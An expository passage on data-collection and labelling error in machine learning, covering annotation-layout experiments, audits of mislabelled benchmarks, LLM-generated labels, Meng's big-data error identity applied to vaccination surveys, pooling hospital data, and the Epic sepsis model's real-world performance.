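In Young's terms, the five missing points are epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source, such as the patients' charts, can reduce. A larger ensemble would not detect it, because all its members are trained on the same codes.

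An analyst who suspects the codes can represent that doubt by adding a second model in which the coders miss one case in four. The two models predict 15 and 20 percent, and their disagreement is 0.003 bits, more than a hundred times the earlier figure but still less than half a percent of the total. To add that model, the analyst must already suspect the error and have some idea of its size, and neither can come from analyzing the coded files alone.

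## Labelling experiments and audits of labels

Measuring the error in a set of labels requires labelling the same cases again. Researchers have done this in experiments, where separate groups label the same items under different conditions, and in audits, where reviewers recheck labels already in use. The experiments show that the design of a labelling task changes the labels people give. The audits have found errors in many widely used test sets, in some cases enough to change the ranking of the models tested on them. But the second group of labellers often disagree among themselves, which leaves it unclear whether the first label was wrong.

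### The same tweets on five screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, which used the same tweets and definitions and differed only in how the screens presented the two questions. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received three labels per version, or about 9,000 labels per version for each question.

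| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

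Version A produced the lowest share of both labels. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them distinguish the categories more sharply. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues suspect that version A is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In versions D and E, each label was rarer when its question came in the second round. This would fit fatigue, but the researchers had not tested for it.

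Reversing the two screens for each tweet (versions B and C) changed the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but it is about twice the standard error expected if the 9,000 labels per version were independent, and labels from the same person are not. An earlier experiment that they summarize, by Beck and others in 2022, found a much larger effect. Annotators labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second.

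To see whether the layout also affects models, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model widely used to classify text, on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested the models on the other 750 and averaged the results of ten training runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. On test labels pooled from all five versions, the models' scores ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 percent for offensive language and from 68.1 to 70.4 percent for hate speech.

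The differences are modest, and a model did no better on test labels from the version it was trained on than on labels from other versions. On a second measure, based only on how well a model ranks the tweets, the choice of test labels mattered more than the choice of training labels. A developer who tests a model on labels from a single layout could therefore misjudge it even if the training data are fine. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the layout when collecting labels.

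The scores also show little about the predicted probabilities. Version D has 25 percent more hate speech labels than version A. A model trained on version D's labels would probably give a higher estimate of how much hate speech a website contains than one trained on version A's, and no test on version D's labels would show that the layout caused the difference.

A person's label for an item can also depend on the items just before it, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed a text seemed more objective when it followed several highly subjective ones. In 2024, Beck and others reported order effects for hate speech and offensive language.

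Instructions can change how much people disagree as well as their average answer. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares 60 people who did an exercise meant to draw on their lived experience with 44 who labelled the same 30 items without it. The first group rated the items as more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78), and their labels were more spread out (an entropy of 2.05 bits against 1.88). Part of the difference in entropy may be an artefact, because each item had about 20 ratings in the first group and 15 in the second, and measured entropy tends to rise with the number of ratings.

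All of these tasks require judgement. Survey researchers have long known that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts, so the results may not apply to a task such as reading a thermometer. But trained experts also disagree about matters that look factual.

### Experts who code the same jobs

Statistical offices ask people what they do for a living, and experts then assign each answer a code from an official list of occupations. *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?*, by Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, compared the codes that several German agencies gave to the same survey answers. Gruber and colleagues report that, in this comparison, experts from different institutes chose the same code 57 percent of the time. Two experts from the same institute agreed about 71 percent of the time at one institute and 84 percent at another.

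These rates make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement is systematic. For a given job description, let p be the shares of experts at the first institute who would choose each code, and q the corresponding shares at the second. Two experts from the first institute agree with probability Σp², two from the second with probability Σq², and one from each with probability Σpq. The average of the first two exceeds the third by

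½ Σ(p − q)²

which is zero if the institutes code alike. Here the average within institutes is 77.5 percent and the rate between them is 57. If the three rates refer to the same two institutes and similar answers, about 20 points of disagreement come from differences between the institutes and another 22 or so from differences between colleagues.

A model can treat disagreement between colleagues as noise and learn how often they choose each code. But if one institute systematically codes "office work, some bookkeeping" as a clerk and another as an accountant, a model trained at the first will be wrong about such answers at the second. Gruber and colleagues attribute such differences partly to unwritten rules that coders pick up from their peers, and conclude that a model cannot be transferred from one institute to another.

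The second institute could retrain the model on its own codes, or the two could agree on common rules, as Massing and colleagues recommend. Neither is urgent for some uses, such as converting occupation codes into scores of social status, which researchers often do. Massing and colleagues found that these scores were fairly reliable, at 0.82 to 0.90, although agreement on the codes was only about 0.5 after correcting for chance. Many disagreements must therefore have been between jobs of similar status.

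Coders can also disagree about an occupation's broadest category, which is the first digit of its code. In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues used specialized software to recode the Dutch answers in a survey of older Europeans. The software's first digit differed from the original for 28 percent of last jobs and 30 percent of current ones. Belloni and colleagues count these differences as coding errors, which assumes the software was right.

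### Rechecking well-known test sets

Unlike label errors in training data, those in test data distort the score people use to choose a model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten test sets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used a method called confident learning to find suspicious ones. A model predicts the label of each case without having trained on it. The method compares these predictions with the recorded labels to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each other class, and so how many errors the test set contains. It then flags that number of cases, starting with those where the model's prediction most strongly favours another label.

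Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged case, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels failed this test. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3 percent and ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

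These rates are lower bounds, because nobody had checked the labels that the method did not flag. For ImageNet, a large collection of photos, experts later reviewed a sample of the unflagged labels and judged 16 percent of them wrong. This raised the estimate for the whole set from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent. But more than half of the errors in that sample were photos that showed two objects, one of which the label named correctly. Without such photos, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9 percent.

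Correcting the ImageNet labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. When the models were scored only on the images whose labels were corrected, however, switching from the original to the corrected labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes better than small ones do. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if correctable errors made up 9 percent of the test set instead of 2.9 percent.

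The selection of images probably exaggerates the reversal. A ResNet-50 network flagged the suspicious images and proposed the alternative labels, so the correctable images are mostly ones where that network's alternative was right. This favours similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. The experiment is good evidence that models can score higher by reproducing wrong labels, but weaker evidence that small models are better when labels are poor.

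### Tests for current language models

Recent audits have found much higher error rates in some of the harder tests for language models. One reason is that people build hard tests by keeping only the questions that current models fail. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key. If the models correctly answer 90 percent of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. About a third of the finished test is then faulty, compared with 5 percent of the original questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines this concentration of label errors in vision benchmarks.

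Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known test of this kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that its makers built it because leading models already scored above 90 percent on popular older tests. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse found that published literature contradicted about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, ran its own check and found 18 percent, so the estimated error rate depends on who judges the answers and by what rule.

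The clearest evidence that such errors change rankings comes from tests in which a system turns a question in plain English into SQL, a language for querying databases. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8 percent) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of the 121 they could check (62.8 percent) in Spider 2.0-Snow. Some mistakes were simple, such as swapping longitude and latitude or counting kindergarten pupils in a question about grades 1 to 12. The most common kind came from misunderstanding the database, for example not noticing that an event could have several rows in a budget table.

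The research team then drew 100 random questions from the larger BIRD development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and reran 16 systems on both versions. The first-place system fell to seventh, the second-place system fell to eleventh, and CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first as its accuracy went from 62 to 81 percent. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. The choice of 100 questions does not explain the low correlation, because the ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set.

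Wrong answer keys explain only part of the change. The team also rewrote ambiguous questions and altered some of the databases so that wrong queries would no longer pass by luck. CHESS went from wrong to right on 26 questions, and only 12 of these involved a correction to the answer alone. For the other 14, the system also had a clearer question or better background information. The new ranking therefore reflects a better test as well as corrected answers. Its details are uncertain, since an accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 or 5 points.

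Some systems lost marks because they had made the same mistakes as the annotators. SFT CodeS-15B, for example, had left out an instruction to ignore duplicates in its answers to two questions where the annotators had also omitted it. On a test where 5 percent of the answers are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes scores 95 percent, and one that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes can score higher.

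Other audits suggest that the problem is widespread, although their figures are less complete. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adapted a technique from educational testing that relates success on each question to the test-taker's ability. The method flags questions that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. Land also points out that benchmark builders often reuse older benchmarks and copy their errors. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reviews public tests of extracting data into a fixed format and reports substantial errors in every one.

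In programming tests, automatic checks take the place of a label. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) recounts that in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, many repairs that pass the checks behave differently from the reference solution. The label is wrong in these cases because the checks are too lenient.

### Error or variation

Audits need a rule for deciding when a label is wrong. Northcutt and colleagues required three votes out of five, a rule that groups several situations together. The figures below break down the labels they counted as errors in three of the test sets.

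| Test set | Size | Counted as errors | Majority for one other label | Majority for both labels or for neither | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10,000 | 54 | 18 | 4 | 32 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 50,000 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 890 | 598 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 725 | 173 | 0 | 552 |

In CIFAR-10, the people checking the labels agreed on a different label for only 18 of the 54 "errors", and for most of the rest they reached no majority. The "errors" in the film reviews are even more doubtful, because the recorded labels, positive or negative, come from the score that the writer gave the film. If three out of five checkers do not find a review positive, the recorded label can still be correct about what the writer thought, since the checkers may have misread the review, or the writer may have given the film a high score and used the text for complaints.

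The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that researchers too readily treat disagreement between annotators as a defect to be removed. In many tasks, such as judging whether a tweet is offensive, there is no single right answer, because the item is ambiguous or because people reasonably see it differently. Plank called such disagreement "human label variation" and urged researchers to keep the individual labels and use them in both training and testing.

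In 2019, Peterson and others created the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. People agreed almost completely on most images, but on some blurred ones the votes split between, for example, cat and dog. Models trained on all the votes for each image performed better on unfamiliar images than models trained on a single label for each.

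The animal in a blurred photo was either a cat or a dog, even if nobody can tell from the picture. Suppose that 90 percent of the photos that look a certain way show cats, and that people who see such a photo say "cat" 70 percent of the time. If the goal is to predict what people will say, the model should predict 70 percent. The disagreement is then aleatoric uncertainty, with a variance of 0.21, and the labels contain no error. If the goal is to predict the species, the correct probability is 90 percent and the variance is 0.09. The same labels then contain data-collection error, which biases the learned probability by 20 points. A majority vote among five people matches neither probability, because it gives "cat" 84 percent of the time.

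The same votes can count as noise or as data-collection error, depending on what the user wants to predict. Kern and colleagues make a similar point about their five screen layouts. If each tweet has one true label, the effects of the layout are errors. If all five sets of labels are equally valid, changing the layout changes what the model learns to predict and causes a distribution shift. The effects matter in either case, because a developer who trains on version A and tests on version D will see a difference that has nothing to do with the tweets.

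Asking annotators the same question again can help to separate the possibilities. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports experiments on four language tasks in which annotators relabelled the same items later and often contradicted themselves. Someone who calls a tweet offensive in March and harmless in May is probably not expressing a settled point of view, so not all variation between people reflects different perspectives. Some of it may come from ambiguity, because even a careful person can waver over a borderline case. Disagreement between two people is better evidence for Plank's view when each gives the same label both times.

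Her argument is strong where the target is a judgement or a reaction, but weaker where a better source could settle the matter. For example, a patient's chart could settle whether the billing code for sepsis was right, and a three-to-two split among five coders reading it would not mean that the patient was 60 percent septic. Most of the SQL errors are also plain mistakes, such as confusing longitude with latitude. But 78 of the 263 faulty examples in BIRD Mini-Dev involved ambiguous questions, for which several answers may have been equally defensible.

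### Labels written by language models

Language models now write labels, grade other models' answers and check labels that people wrote. Their mistakes are a form of data-collection error, but a single model may label an entire dataset. If one radiologist instead of ten had labelled all the scans in the earlier example, differences between radiologists would have given the share of diseased scans a standard error of 5 percentage points instead of 1.6. Relying on a single language model carries the same risk, and running it several times would average out only the random part of its mistakes.

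The medical benchmark MedCalc tests models on calculating a clinical score from a patient's notes, and its makers used a language model to help derive the correct answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit that flagged an answer when at least four of five automated reviews found it suspicious. Some of the faulty answers used a value wrongly extracted from the notes, and others combined the values incorrectly. In a third group, the notes lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the right response would have been to decline. Physicians checked seven of the flagged cases and agreed with the audit on all of them. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because a method that is right only 65 percent of the time would still get all seven right about one time in twenty.

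Language models that review human labels find many errors, but they also miss some and raise false alarms. The tool that Jin and Zhu used runs on OpenAI's o3 model and can query the database. Of the examples it flagged, 83 percent in BIRD and 89 percent in Spider were actual errors. It found 86 percent of the 161 BIRD errors that an earlier team of experts had reported. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the AI judges missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a human annotator found. An audit that relies on such judges alone will therefore tend to understate the error rate.

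People who confirm a model's findings may also accept them too readily. Kern and colleagues warn that annotators who review suggested labels can anchor on the suggestion. The experts in the SQL audit read the tool's reasons before deciding, although two of them assessed each case independently and ran their own queries. The audit would have measured the tool's accuracy more fairly if it had mixed in unflagged examples and not told the experts which examples the tool had flagged.

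When labels record preferences, judges may disagree about how many are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a check of 8,552 test cases in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers flagged 450 cases as suspicious, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of them as errors. At least two of three models from different companies agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The count varies fivefold depending on how strict the rule is. Even the 38 are uncertain, because the three models may share biases that the people who chose the replies did not.

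Researchers sometimes test whether labelling mistakes matter by adding random ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test in which AI judges label the responses, reports 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at the rates at which judges had disagreed, and in some runs at higher rates. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an average correlation of at least 0.93 with the original. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out systematic bias. A judge that mistakes a polite tone for a safe answer would favour polite models over blunt ones, whereas random flips affect all models in much the same way.

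## Large samples checked against known totals

Data-collection error is usually hard to measure, because people collect data when they do not know the truth. Sometimes the truth becomes known later, as when an election shows how a country voted or official records show how many people have had a vaccine dose. Statisticians can then subtract the true figure from the estimate. In such comparisons, datasets with hundreds of thousands of records have been less accurate than a careful survey of a thousand people.

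### An exact formula for the error

Take a population of N people, and let G be 1 for those who are vaccinated and 0 for the others. Let R be 1 for the n people whose answers are in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let f = n/N be the share recorded. With E for the average over the whole population, the recorded average is E(RG)/E(R). Its error is

E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)]/E(R) = Cov(R, G)/f

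A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The middle factor is the same as √((N − n)/n).

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and a survey records 60 of them and 40 of the others. The recorded share is 60 percent, which is 10 points too high. Here ρ is 0.067, the middle factor is 3 and σ is 0.5, and their product is 0.1, which equals the 10-point error.

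*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) presents this identity and interprets its three factors as data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are true. But nobody can estimate ρ from the data alone, because R is 1 for everyone in them. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, which is 0.00007 for a population of 230 million.

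### What 2.3 million answers are worth

Meng used a survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Suppose the correlation is this size, the race is tied, and 1 percent of 230 million eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, state their preference. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, also 2.5 points. The 2.3 million answers therefore give an estimate of Trump's share about as accurate as one from 400 random answers.

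A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005, for example if 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answer and 1.05 percent of the other voters do. Collecting more answers in the same way would not help. In every row below, the error is 2.5 points and the data are about as informative as 400 random answers.

| Share of voters recorded | Answers | Supporters who answer | Others who answer | Size of the correlation |
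|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 0.95% | 1.05% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 23 million | 9.5% | 10.5% | 0.017 |
| 50% | 115 million | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.05 |

The effective sample size is the size of the random sample that would have the same expected error, and it is approximately σ² divided by the squared error. It therefore adds no information beyond the error itself, but it shows how little the extra records contributed.

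The error stays the same, but the usual margin of error shrinks. With 2.3 million answers, the margin is 0.06 points, so the estimate misses the truth by 76 standard errors. In a state with 2.3 million voters, a 1 percent sample with the same response rates would also be off by 2.5 points, but only by 7.6 standard errors. Meng calls this pattern the "Law of Large Populations" and found it in the 2016 data, where the true result tended to lie further outside the 95 percent interval in states with more voters. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a 2024 election poll.

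Meng calls the resulting false confidence the "Big Data Paradox". The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) traces the paradox to error bars that cover only sampling error and leave out bias. It also warns against assuming that a very large dataset is nearly as good as a complete one. If the data cover 99 percent of an evenly split population, the error is at most about half a point, even if everyone missing is on the same side. At 80 percent coverage, the error can reach 12.5 points.

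### Three surveys of vaccination

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared official figures with three surveys from the first half of 2021 that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its users each day. That survey had about 250,000 responses per week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave. The Axios–Ipsos poll had about 1,000 per wave, from an online panel recruited by drawing addresses at random.

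By May, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Household Pulse by 14. The largest error of the Axios–Ipsos poll was 4.2 points. About 60 percent of adults had received a dose by then, so the variance of a yes-or-no answer, σ², was about 0.24, and an error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about eight people. The usual margin of error for 250,000 answers would be 0.2 points.

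The benchmark came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which compiles vaccination records from across the country. Those records contain mistakes too, but a 5 percent error in the official count would change the gap by only about 3 percentage points.

Facebook's users included 87 percent of American adults, so they were not an obviously unsuitable group to survey. The survey's operators weighted the answers to match the population in age and gender, but not in education. After weighting, 79 percent of respondents had attended college, compared with 61 percent of adults. People with more education were probably more likely to get vaccinated early, though these figures do not show how much of the survey's error came from the difference in education.

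A random design does not guarantee a good estimate either. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey there had about 25,000 responses per week and overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly chosen people was off by 14 points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of nine people. Only 55 percent of the people selected responded, and weighting by age, gender, education and other characteristics did not remove the bias.

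### The reply from the survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who had helped design and run the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* to a preprint of the American study that had put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination. But they objected that the identity measures only how well a survey estimates a population average, when they had built theirs to detect local outbreaks and follow trends.

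They considered using the survey to rank the states by vaccination rate, for example to decide where to send help. They simulated random samples of different sizes to find how large a sample had to be to rank the states as accurately as the Facebook survey did. On March 27, 2021, close to the survey's worst day for this purpose, it had to include nearly 4,000 people. The required size was over 70,000 earlier in the year and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. These numbers are far above 20 but well below the 250,000 answers that the survey collected each week.

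Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that the correlation ρ can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their example, the population consists of two equal groups. In the first, 2 percent of people respond. In the second, 0.5 percent respond, and people are half as likely to be vaccinated as those in the first. The first group therefore makes up 80 percent of the respondents. When 20 percent of the first group are vaccinated, the true overall rate is 15 percent and the survey estimate is 18 percent. When 80 percent are vaccinated, the true rate is 60 percent and the estimate is 72 percent. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and the correlation also rises.

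The Indian data are further evidence that ρ is a poor measure for comparing surveys. Yang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.0040 in India and 0.0079 in the United States, and concluded that selection bias was more substantial in the American survey. But their average estimates imply that, if respondents answered truthfully, vaccinated people were nearly five times as likely as unvaccinated people to be among the respondents in India, but only 1.6 times as likely in the United States. The Indian correlation is lower because the survey reached a much smaller share of adults, about one in 45,000, compared with one in 1,100 in the United States.

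The identity also assumes that people answer correctly. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a random sample claims to be vaccinated, when only half are. The error is 50 points, and calculating ρ from it would give a strong correlation even though selection was random. Conversely, if only vaccinated people respond but half of them misread the question, the survey will show the correct 50 percent, and ρ will seem to be zero.

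Misreporting could explain part of the difference between the real surveys. The two large ones asked respondents directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, so unvaccinated people could say yes without claiming to be vaccinated themselves. Reinhart and Tibshirani present this only as a possibility, because no experiment had compared the wordings.

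Meng had stated both limits in 2018, writing that the identity requires trustworthy answers and that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. The reply therefore does not refute the identity or vindicate the survey's national estimates. But it does show that selection bias may not account for all 17 points of error, and that a dataset's effective sample size depends on the question being asked.

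### Changes over time and gaps between groups

Yang and colleagues calculated effective sample sizes for several other questions. The median was 15 for the level of vaccination in the United States and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. In India, the medians were 2 and 1,922. Much of the bias is the same in consecutive weeks, so subtracting one week's estimate from the next week's removes most of it.

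The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, but vaccination was rising by only about 3.5 points a week. The errors also added up over time, and between February and May the survey's estimate rose from 21 to 77 percent while the official figure rose from 16 to 62. The survey exaggerated the total increase by about a fifth, as in Reinhart and Tibshirani's example, where the survey always shows 1.2 times the true rate. It was useful for seeing whether vaccination was speeding up or slowing down, but less useful for estimating how many people had been vaccinated since February.

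The effective sample size for the difference between women and men was 1,999. The survey correctly showed that more women than men were vaccinated, but its median gap was 5 points, while the official one was 7.

The researchers also used the official vaccination figures to correct the survey's estimate of vaccine hesitancy, for which no official figure exists. This correction raised the effective sample size from 13 to 7,896. This is weaker evidence, because the correction and the benchmark both relied on a model fitted to the Axios–Ipsos poll, so some agreement between them was to be expected.

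### From a population average to a prediction

Selection can distort a population average without distorting f(y|x), the relation that a supervised model learns, as long as being in the data does not depend on the outcome among people with the same x. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) treats selection as a missing-data problem, so this is the same condition as for dropping incomplete records.

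Suppose 60 percent of adults attended college, and 70 percent of them are vaccinated, compared with 40 percent of other adults. The overall vaccination rate is then 58 percent. If 1.2 percent of adults who attended college answer a survey, but only 0.6 percent of other adults do, the survey will show a rate of 62.5 percent. A model with education as a feature will still correctly estimate the rates for the two groups as 70 and 40 percent, and an analyst who knows how many adults attended college can use those rates to recover the 58 percent.

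Meng's identity still applies within each group. In this example, ρ is zero among people with the same education, although it is positive in the whole population. If vaccinated people were also more willing to respond than unvaccinated people with the same education, ρ would be positive within the groups and the model's estimated rates would be too high.

Effective sample sizes do not carry over directly to predictions about individuals, where most of the error is often noise. Suppose a model predicts each voter's choice in the tied race, and selection makes its probabilities wrong by 2.5 percentage points. The expected squared error for one voter rises from 0.25 to 0.2506, an increase of about 0.25%. A forecast of the national result averages millions of such predictions, so the noise nearly vanishes but the 2.5-point error remains, and the same flaw in the data can make the forecast wrong.

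The identity applies more directly to testing. G can be any number attached to each case, including the loss of an already trained model. The error in the measured average loss is then the product of the same three factors, with ρ now the correlation between being in the test data and the loss. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 percent of all cases, and the test data contain 0.9 percent of the cases it gets wrong and 1.025 percent of those it gets right. The measured error rate will be 18 percent, however many test cases there are.

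Survey statisticians have also met this problem when using predictive models. *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling* (2020) points out that the outcomes of test cases are already known, so a test is useful only if its errors carry over to cases outside the sample. In simulations for *Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (2017), the proposed method of estimating prediction error failed when a case's chance of selection depended strongly on the model's errors.

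Since ρ is unknown before deployment, analysts can instead calculate how bad the loss could be. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) does this for the case where analysts have no outcomes from the target population. They know the distribution there of some variables that influence selection, such as income and education, but only the mean and variance of others, such as disability. The method reweights the data to match the target population on the first set of variables and assumes the worst case for the second.

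Suppose disability is the only variable in the second set, and a model is wrong for 10 percent of patients without a disability and 30 percent of those with one. The bound on the error rate is then at least 30 percent, as if every patient in the target population had a disability. In tests on simulated data and hospital records, Liu and colleagues found that the bound was close to the true loss. The bound is valid only if the two sets of variables together include everything that links selection to the features and outcomes, and if every kind of patient in the target population also occurs in the data. Unlike Meng's identity, it can be used before the truth is known, but it depends on these assumptions.

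### Adding data from other hospitals

When a hospital has too few records to train a model, it can borrow records from elsewhere. This reduces estimation uncertainty but can introduce bias. Suppose a hospital has 100 past patients with certain readings, and the true risk for such patients is 20 percent. Its own estimate has a standard error of 4 points. If it adds 900 patients from another hospital where the risk is 22 percent, the typical error of the pooled estimate falls to 2.2 points. If the risk at the other hospital is 26 percent, the typical error rises to 5.6 points. Here the extra data help only if the two risks differ by less than about 4 points, and the hospital cannot know this in advance.

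Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Each hospital contributed 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

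Adding a second hospital's data usually changed the score, but sometimes lowered it. With logistic regression, data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Sometimes another hospital's data worked better than a hospital's own. At hospital 73, a model trained only on patients from hospital 199 scored 0.06 higher than one trained on local patients. Only 1.9 percent of patients at hospital 73 died, so its training data contained fewer than 30 deaths, which may explain why the outside data worked better.

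To choose among sources, Shen and colleagues measured how much two hospitals differed by how easily a trained classifier could tell their patients apart. They then added either the three most similar hospitals or the three least similar.

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
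| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the differences are small. At death rates of 5 to 10 percent, 400 test patients include only 20 to 40 deaths, so differences of one or two hundredths could be due to chance even though the researchers averaged over repeated runs. Across all pairs of hospitals, the similarity score correlated only weakly with the change in AUC (−0.30, or about 9 percent of the variation). Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict the change. The type of model also mattered, since a neural network tested at hospital 443 improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

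The election and vaccination studies show that when sampling is biased, the error persists as the sample grows, while the stated margin of error shrinks. Shen and colleagues cite them as evidence that the estimates get worse, which the studies do not show. Adding a new data source, however, can increase the error itself, because it changes the mix of patients the model learns from.

A model's overall score can also rise while its accuracy falls for some patients. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC but lowered accuracy in the worst-served group of patients from 75 to 50 percent, although the researchers suspect that small numbers explain the drop. AUC also depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are correct. A model trained mostly on hospitals where 5 to 10 percent of patients die could rank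 the patients of hospital 73 well and still give most of them a risk several times too high.

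## Predictive systems checked against outcomes in use

The hospital in the running example took its sepsis labels from billing codes. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to many American hospitals, did the same when it built a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals later used. Researchers have since compared that model's predictions with what happened to patients. They have also checked an algorithm that selects patients for extra care and several models that read chest X-rays. All of these had looked accurate in some earlier test but fell short in these checks, and the evidence on why is stronger for some than for others.

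### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using the patient's record. The inputs include antibiotics that a doctor has already ordered.

In 2021, Wong and others at the University of Michigan compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and 0.5 for random guessing. With alerts at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the septic ones (67 percent). Flagging the same number at random would have missed 82 percent on average. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight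 patients to find one case.

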